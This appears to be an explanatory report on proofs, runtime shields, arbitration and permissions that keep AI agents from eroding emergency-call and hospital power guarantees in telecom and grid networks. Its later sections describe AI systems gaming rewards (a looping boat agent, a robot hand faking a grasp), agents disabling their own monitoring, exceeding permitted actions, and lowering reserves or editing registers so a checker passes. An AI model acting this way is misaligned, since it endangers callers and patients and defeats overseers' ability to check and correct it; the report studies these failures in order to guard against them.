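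The proof assumes that the list of steps is complete. If one of the ten lines fails, o is still at most 8, but the nine remaining lines may have room for only one emergency call. If a software update lets calls from a neighboring cell skip the admission rule, a ninth ordinary call can get in. If an agent is allowed to change the size of the reserve, the proof must check that step too. When a neural network chooses the reserve, the operator can use the network's proved minimum. A proved minimum of two lines is enough for this invariant, even if the network usually reserves five.

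### Why not just test the agent?

The best argument for proof is that there are too many situations to test one by one. A network with 2,000 links has almost two million pairs of links that could fail together. An operator who tested one pair every night would need more than 5,000 years to test them all.

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), Dalrymple, who directs the Safeguarded AI program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that tests of power grid agents can reach only a tiny share of situations, and that a patch for one failure may cause another. For example, a rule that stops an agent from shutting down a power station during high demand could also block a necessary emergency shutdown. Klamkin and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary testing can mislead, because neural networks for grid planning may produce plans that are less than 1% worse than the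 best plan on average but more than 100% worse on some inputs from the same range.

The usual objection is that a proof covers only its world model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield can't protect against it. Someone who forgot to test for a flooded substation may also forget to include one in the model.

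The reply is correct, but proof still has an advantage over testing. Dalrymple imagines a transformer overheating in an unexpected heat wave just as clouds reduce solar power. A tester has to think of that combination, whereas a proof covers every combination of high temperature and low solar output as long as the model allows for both. Proof therefore helps most when the individual dangers are familiar but their combinations are too numerous to test, and it doesn't protect against a danger that nobody has listed.

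### When an assumption fails while the agent is running

A shield built on a model may block every action or allow a harmful one when something happens that the model excludes. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tried repairing the specification automatically. In their main example, a mine's water pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, to avoid an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

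The repair works as follows:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether the guarantees are still achievable under the weaker assumptions.
4. If they aren't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too.
5. The software builds a new shield and the agent resumes.

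In the mine, the repaired rule was to pump when the water is high unless there is methane. In simulation, agents with the repairing shield followed the repaired rules in every run. A controller built from the original specification succeeded every time in training but failed every time once methane and high water coincided. Agents trained with average limits, as in a constrained decision process, also did well in training but then succeeded only about 1% of the time.

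When Georgescu and colleagues tried to build the shield, they also wanted to guarantee that high water would always clear eventually. The software reported that this was impossible because methane might never go away, so they had to add the assumption that the mine is sometimes free of methane for two steps in a row.

The perfect score is for a weaker guarantee, since the mine can now stay flooded while there is methane. A hospital's guarantee could be weakened in the same way. In the earlier example, the utility could shed 40 MW without disconnecting the hospital. If its specification assumes that no shortage exceeds 40 MW and a 45 MW shortage occurs, the software might repair the hospital's guarantee by adding "unless the shortage exceeds 40 MW". That may be unavoidable, but the software should not choose which guarantee to weaken. The operator can require it to follow the published priority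 order and to alert the hospital whenever the hospital's guarantee changes.

Repairs also take time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that they can be slow for large specifications. A fallback controller has to protect the service in the meantime. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's authority to act should match what it can work out and check. By that standard, an agent should lose its authority over emergency capacity as soon as an assumption fails, and regain it only after someone has approved the repaired specification.

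### Safeguarded AI and the cost of proofs

Safeguarded AI has almost £60 million to make such proofs practical. Under its plan, experts and AI systems would turn requirements, such as a minimum number of minutes of backup power, into equations. An AI would then produce a specialized controller and a proof that the controller meets those requirements. A separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the controller, and monitors would then check whether the proof's assumptions still held.

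Dalrymple names power grids and phone networks as uses, but these uses were still aims in June 2025. Researchers were developing the mathematical languages for describing such systems, and the two applied projects Dalrymple mentions concerned drug manufacturing and clinical trials. The goal for phone networks was to manage capacity with "provable guarantees against complete system failure", which is weaker than guaranteeing priority. For example, Optus's network had not failed completely in September 2025, because ordinary calls still connected.

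AI-written proofs could reduce the work of verification without anyone having to trust the AI, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. For CB-VER, Zhang and colleagues used Lean to prove that the method is sound for any network that fits its model. Each new network then needs only automatic checks and a short specification, which took 22 to 61 lines of code in their tests. Three of the seven specifications took two or three attempts to get right. A companion tool can write the specifications if an engineer supplies the marked links.

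None of this work measures how much effort AI saves, and two tasks would remain even if proofs became easier to produce. One is building accurate models of network equipment, which Wang and colleagues describe as labor-intensive. A valid proof doesn't show that a router behaves like its model. The other is checking the specification for omissions. If it covers calls to 000 and 112 but omits 106, Australia's text emergency number, Lean will accept a valid proof even though deaf callers are unprotected.

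### What only a live test can show

A routing proof doesn't cover the phone, the radio link or the software that registers an emergency call. A test call depends on all of them, so it can fail even when every proof is valid. A failover drill switches off working equipment on purpose to see whether the backup takes over. Fault injection is more general and includes feeding a system false readings, delays or forbidden commands. Each can expose a false assumption:

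| Assumption in the proof | Test that could show it is false |
|---|---|
| Traffic moves to a backup route quickly enough | switch off a link and time how long test calls take to connect |
| Routers behave like their models | compare the predicted routes with the actual ones after the switch-off |
| A mast's battery still holds its rated charge | disconnect the mains at some masts, with a generator on site |
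| The shield is connected and working | submit a forbidden command that the equipment will ignore if it gets through |
| The monitor notices broken assumptions | replay readings from outside the assumed range |

The slow switching between networks after the Optus outage shows why the first of these tests should measure time.

If a model is wrong about at least 5% of link failures, 59 drills on randomly chosen links have at least a 95% chance of exposing an error. If it is wrong about only one link in 2,000, the same drills have about a 3% chance of exposing the error. Operators should therefore add drills on the links that matter most to emergency calls.

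Disconnecting a link for a drill is risky because it uses up a backup. If the network can survive only one link failure, an unplanned failure during the drill could cut off callers. A network proved to survive any two link failures can withstand one unplanned failure during the drill, provided that the model is right. The operator should still start with a small area at a quiet hour, and be able to reconnect the link immediately.

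Drill results also go out of date. An operator can rerun a 20-minute proof after every change an agent makes to the configuration, but can't switch off 59 links each time. A practical rule is to repeat the relevant drills whenever new router software, a new phone model, an aging battery or another change affects the proof's assumptions.

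## How can a guarantee fail after every check has passed?

An emergency call can fail even when the proof is valid and the shield works as designed. This happens when the rule covers the wrong thing, when several controllers pass their checks separately but then act together, or when the agent can change the checker, and each problem needs a different remedy.

### A rule about lines does not protect callers

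In the earlier cell with ten lines, ordinary calls can never hold more than eight. Suppose an energy-saving agent switches off the mast on a quiet night. Ordinary calls now hold no lines, so the invariant is still true, and the configuration still lists two reserved lines. A shield that checks only these two facts allows the action, and a driver who crashes nearby has no signal. The network's call records won't show the failure.

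Agents have a strong incentive to switch cells off. Base stations use 60–80% of a mobile network's energy, according to *QoS-Aware Energy Optimization via Cell Switching in Heterogeneous Networks* (2026). *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) calculated that cells in a real 4G and 5G group could be off for 79% of the week on average, and that about a third could stay off all week. A mast on a remote road may look like one of these because it carries almost no traffic until someone has an accident.

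The agent can switch the mast back on, but *UAV-Assisted Resilience in 6G and Beyond Network Energy Saving* (2025) notes that this may take several minutes. If a flood starts while the mast is off and people make 150 emergency calls an hour, as in the earlier 5-erlang example, they will make 12 or 13 during a five-minute restart. Where no other mast is in range, none of these calls will connect.

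Operators already have a partial remedy. *ComBO* (2026) describes networks with two layers of cells. Capacity cells serve busy spots and can sleep when traffic is low, while coverage cells stay on and provide a minimum service over a wide area. An operator can therefore let the agent switch off only capacity cells. Better still, it can write the rule about callers:

for every place that has coverage when all masts are on: at least one active mast reaches it and has two lines reserved for emergency calls

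*ComBO* proposes adding a high-altitude platform that covers the whole area, so that coverage cells can sleep too. The rule above would allow this, but a single fault on the platform could then cut off everyone. The operator should require the rule to hold even if any one mast or platform fails. Such requirements reduce the energy savings. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) found that stricter service limits left cells switched off for less time.

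### How optimization finds the people a rule leaves out

A rule can also name a category that doesn't include everyone it should, as when Texas utilities' lists omitted most gas facilities. A patient who has just come home with a ventilator may not be on the register yet. If an elderly person's alarm pendant dials a private monitoring center, the network will treat it as an ordinary call.

An optimizing agent makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose a utility must disconnect 15 of 45 feeders, and one of them supplies an unregistered patient. If the utility picks feeders at random, the patient has a one-in-three chance of losing power. An agent that minimizes compensation picks the 15 cheapest feeders. If the patient's feeder is among them, the agent will disconnect it every time there is a shortage of this size. Keeping that feeder on would mean paying more compensation, and neither the agent's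 score nor its constraints account for the patient.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems. In many of them, the system met a written goal but missed its purpose. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

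A traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is closer to shared infrastructure. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all cars. The agent controlled a car on a highway on-ramp and stopped it there, so highway traffic stayed fast while the cars behind it waited forever. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 100 km/h and three cars on the ramp stand still. The average speed is 87 km/h. If letting the three cars merge would slow everyone to 70 km/h, the agent earns a higher reward by keeping them on the ramp.

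*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three types. All of them can occur in phone networks and power grids:

| Error | Traffic example | Phone network or power grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | the score puts too little weight on journey time compared with smooth driving | an emergency call counts for one millionth of the success rate |
| Wrong concept | average speed stands in for journey time | reserved lines stand in for callers who get through |
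| Too narrow a scope | the city monitors only highways, so congestion moves to local streets | the utility monitors only registered patients |

The remedy depends on the error. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed objectives, which designers usually fix by changing the reward, from missing constraints, which they fix by changing what the environment allows. The sleeping mast is mainly a problem of a missing constraint. Removing the mast from the list of those the agent may switch off would reliably keep it on, whereas raising the reward for connected calls would not.

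One fix is rarely enough. In another of the 26 cases, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and the hiders won by running away forever. After the researchers added walls, the agents exploited errors in the simulated physics, and the hiders learned to push the seekers' ramps out through the walls. Dharna and colleagues conclude that new objectives should "remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation."

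An operator therefore needs to check separately whether the rule achieved its purpose. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks to test language-model agents that repair live software. The first measures whether the service works while new traffic keeps arriving. The second restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and confirms that data and safeguards are intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that "repaired" an overloaded service by turning traffic away would fail. The best model passed both checks in 64.3% of trials, although many failures came from wrong diagnoses or incomplete repairs rather than shortcuts.

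For a phone network, the first check would be a test call, which fails when the mast is off. The second could confirm that batteries are charged and that neighboring masts can still take over. But people have to choose where to put the test phones, and an operator that forgets the remote road when writing the rule may forget it again when placing them.

### Two correct checks and no free line

Now suppose the rule is right. A cell has four free lines, and one must stay free for an emergency call. Controller A accepts ordinary calls from a crowded neighboring cell, and controller B accepts new ordinary calls. Each wants three lines:

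| Step | Controller A | Controller B | Free lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 4 | reads 4 | 4 |
| 2 | checks that 4 − 3 leaves 1: passes | checks that 4 − 3 leaves 1: passes | 4 |
| 3 | takes 3 | | 1 |
| 4 | | takes the last line and can't get the other 2 | 0 |

Both controllers did the arithmetic correctly, but together they asked for six lines. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which action happens first. The earlier proof that ordinary calls never hold more than eight lines doesn't apply here, because it treats checking and accepting a call as a single step, while in this case another controller can act between the two.

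Such overlaps are common. If each controller acts once a second at a random moment and takes 20 milliseconds between reading and acting, the two overlap in about 4% of seconds, or roughly 3,500 times a day. Most overlaps do no harm because the cell has plenty of free lines. A test on a quiet network could therefore run for weeks without showing the fault.

A lock prevents the race by letting only one controller work with the lines at a time:

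1. Controller A takes the lock, and controller B has to wait.
2. A reads 4, confirms that one line would remain, takes three and releases the lock.
3. B takes the lock and reads 1. Its check fails, so it takes nothing.

If A crashes while it holds the lock, B waits forever, even if B only needs to give lines back. A lease solves this by expiring after a set time, such as 100 milliseconds. But if A has only frozen, it may resume after its lease has expired and act on its old reading of four free lines. To prevent that, the cell can number the leases and reject any command that carries an old number.

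### A stale check at Amazon

An out-of-date check caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program made plans for directing traffic to a database service, and three independent copies of another program applied them. The programs were ordinary automation, not AI agents. Each copy checked only once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the current one.

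One copy ran unusually slowly, and while it was working, a second copy put a much newer plan into effect. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because the check it had made at the start was out of date. The second copy's clean-up process deleted the old plan, which left the service's main address empty. New connections failed for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the damage because the automation couldn't.

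Leases caused more trouble during the recovery. Another system's leases on Amazon's physical servers had expired during the outage. Once the database was back, the system had so many leases to set up again that they timed out before it could finish. It made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of it. Later that day, people phoning companies that used Amazon's call-center service got busy tones or failed connections. An operator that uses leases to protect emergency lines should test what happens when all the leases expire at once.

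AWS also described how automatic health checks repeatedly took working equipment out of service. It planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers, could remove when checks failed. A phone operator could similarly limit how many masts in a district its agents may switch off in an hour, which would reduce the damage even if every other check were wrong.

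### What a central arbiter can and can't see

Operators can replace locks with an arbiter, a single program that receives requests from all controllers. In the four-line example, the arbiter receives two requests for three lines and grants three in total. An arbiter can also resolve conflicts over a single setting. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) studies an energy-saving program and a coverage program that both control a cell's transmission power. The cell can use only one value, so an arbiter has to choose it.

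Other conflicts are harder to find. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, describe three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two programs give the same setting different values. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same measure of performance. In an implicit conflict, one program harms another's results as a side effect. For example, one program might lower the power of a mast while another moves phones towards it. The two programs change different settings, so a lock on either setting won't prevent the conflict.

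Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers and found little end-to-end testing of implicit conflicts. They also found significant gaps in research on conflicts between fast and slow controllers, and on checking whether an arbiter has actually resolved a conflict. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as programs are added. With 100 programs there are 4,950 pairs, and Wadud and colleagues note that some controllers are already sized for potentially hundreds of programs.

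Many arbiters also have the wrong goal for emergency calls. The one in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) weighs the expected benefit of intervening against the cost, so it may leave a conflict alone if the cost is too high. A finite penalty has the same weakness. The system in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) starts looking for a conflict after a performance measure has missed its target. That may be early enough for slow video, but an emergency call may already have failed. An arbiter is still useful if the operator keeps the emergency line out of its control and lets it divide the other three lines freely.

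An operator can avoid coordination by giving A a fixed quota of two lines and B a quota of one. A and B can then never take more than three lines together, whatever their timing. But B can't use A's lines even when A doesn't need them.

### Storing the assumptions behind each decision

Locks and quotas solve particular conflicts between known controllers. Belter and Głąbowski found no unified method for assuring that different control loops work safely together when they depend on the same changing network. Their review covered research on radio controllers, simulated copies of networks, language-model agents and runtime checks.

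They propose storing each decision in three parts: the action, the assumptions that make it acceptable, and the resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid only while its assumptions are true and its dependencies stay within acceptable limits. In the four-line example, A's decision to take three lines assumes that four are free. If B takes its lines first, that assumption is false, and a separate assurance program must reconsider A's decision before it takes effect. The final check and the action must happen as one step, or another controller could act between them.

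A neural network doesn't supply a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest assembling one from the operator's own rules, a record of the network's state when the agent decided, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and experience of when similar decisions worked. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. When it is, the assurance program can start by treating a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Conditions in a busy network change constantly, so this cautious rule might lead the program to reject a large share of useful actions.

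Once a decision is no longer valid, the program can modify, delay or reject it, or undo it if it has already taken effect. In the earlier example, where an energy agent wants to switch off a carrier, the program could reduce the carrier's power instead. This would save some energy and keep the carrier ready for the expected surge.

All of this takes time, and the time available is only part of the control cycle:

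time for checking ≤ length of the cycle − time for deciding − time for carrying out the action

If a controller runs on a 10-millisecond cycle and needs six milliseconds to decide and two to act, the check must finish in the remaining two. If the check is late, the proposed default is to reject the lower-priority action and let the higher-priority one proceed. This puts a guarantee at risk, because a high-priority action isn't necessarily safe. A high-priority controller that asked for all four lines would get the emergency line whenever the check was late. For actions that affect protected services, a late check should block both actions, as with a shield.

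Belter and Głąbowski leave open what to do when two controllers are equally critical. Suppose one controller needs a mast's last free capacity for emergency calls and another needs it for an ambulance crew's data link. If both have top priority, the program might grant whichever request arrived a few milliseconds earlier, which is a bad way to choose between patients. The operator can reduce the problem by reserving a minimum capacity for each service, but someone still has to set an order in advance for the capacity above that minimum. The proposal is an initial design and formal model, so how fast it runs and how well it handles many controllers still need testing.

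### When the agent can change the checker

The remedies so far depend on the checker staying intact. AI agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks in 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Protecting a priority guarantee means protecting the checking program, its settings and its data. If an agent can lower the required number of reserved lines from two to zero, the checker will correctly report that the reserve meets the requirement. The check will also pass if the agent removes a hospital from the register. An agent can do this without planning to defeat the checker. If it is told to reduce refused calls and can edit the reserve, lowering the reserve is an effective way to do so.

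An agent can also mislead a checker without changing it. In one case that Dharna and colleagues describe, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. An operator can similarly add evidence that the agent doesn't produce, such as test calls from phones that a different team controls.

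### Separate permissions

Telling an agent not to touch the checker isn't enough. Fu and colleagues cite tests in which coding agents with vague instructions went beyond their permitted actions in 55.8–67.8% of runs. With permissions, the system refuses a forbidden command whatever the agent has concluded. On Bilal and colleagues' autonomy scale, an agent may have permission to draft a change but not to apply it. Zhang and colleagues' *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* sets out a network architecture in which a language model drafts the change, and separate controllers, verifiers and approval systems decide whether it takes effect.

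For the ten-line cell, the permissions could be:

| Item | What the agent may do | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call admission | change it within the limits | the agent |
| Number of reserved lines | read it and propose a change | two authorized people |
| Register of protected sites | read it and report possible errors | the staff who maintain it |
| Measurements of free lines and battery charge | read them | only the measuring equipment writes them |
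| Checking program | nothing | engineers who don't operate the agent |

Fu and colleagues use a similar separation in their tests. The agent can read measurements but not alter them, and it has no access to the checks used to judge its work. Missing or malformed evidence counts as a failure. A network should also treat missing data as a failure, because a mast that stops sending reports could otherwise appear to have no problems.

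Permissions also have to cover requests that pass through other agents. If the energy agent can't change the reserve itself but can ask a maintenance agent to change it, the restriction does little. The system should check who originally made the request, not just which program delivered it.

### Limits in the equipment itself

The strongest separation enforces the limit in the last device that acts. A base station can reject any ordinary call that would use the reserved line, even if the command comes from a trusted controller. This would also prevent the race in the four-line example, because the station would process A's request first and then reject B's, with only one line left. On the mast with the 8 kWh battery, the charging equipment could stop all sales at 6 kWh. A hospital's feeder could have a switch that staff can open only by hand at the substation.

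Local limits keep working if the central controller fails or an attacker takes it over. But a base station can't detect that a neighboring mast is off, so it can't enforce a coverage rule by itself. A limit that is hard to change can also be dangerous when circumstances change. If a fire breaks out at the substation, someone may have to disconnect the hospital's feeder quickly, so substation staff need a manual control and the authority to use it. The operator must also restrict software updates to the device that enforces the limit, since an update could remove it.

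### Human approval for changes to limits

People can review each change to the limits because these changes are much rarer than a fast controller's individual actions. Reviewers need to see how each change would affect callers. In the ten-line example, a request to "reduce the reserve from two lines to one" should state that this would raise refused emergency calls from 0.07% to 0.98% on a normal day, and from 9.2% to 16.6% in a flood, because the request sounds harmless without those figures. The figures should come from a program that the agent can't edit.

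Approval rules can be stricter for changes in one direction than in the other. With the earlier floor of two lines, for example, the agent could raise the reserve by itself, because ordinary callers would lose the capacity. Lowering the reserve below two should always require approval, and if nobody answers the request, the old limit should stay in place. When both services competing for capacity are protected, a person should approve a change in either direction, since more capacity for emergency calls could mean less for the ambulance crew's data link.

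Approvals become less useful if an agent sends engineers too many proposals. An engineer who has accepted 200 harmless proposals in a month may accept the next one without reading it. The operator can limit the number of proposals and occasionally insert a harmful one as a test, with the equipment set to ignore it. If engineers approve the test proposal, the operator learns of the weakness before it affects an emergency caller.
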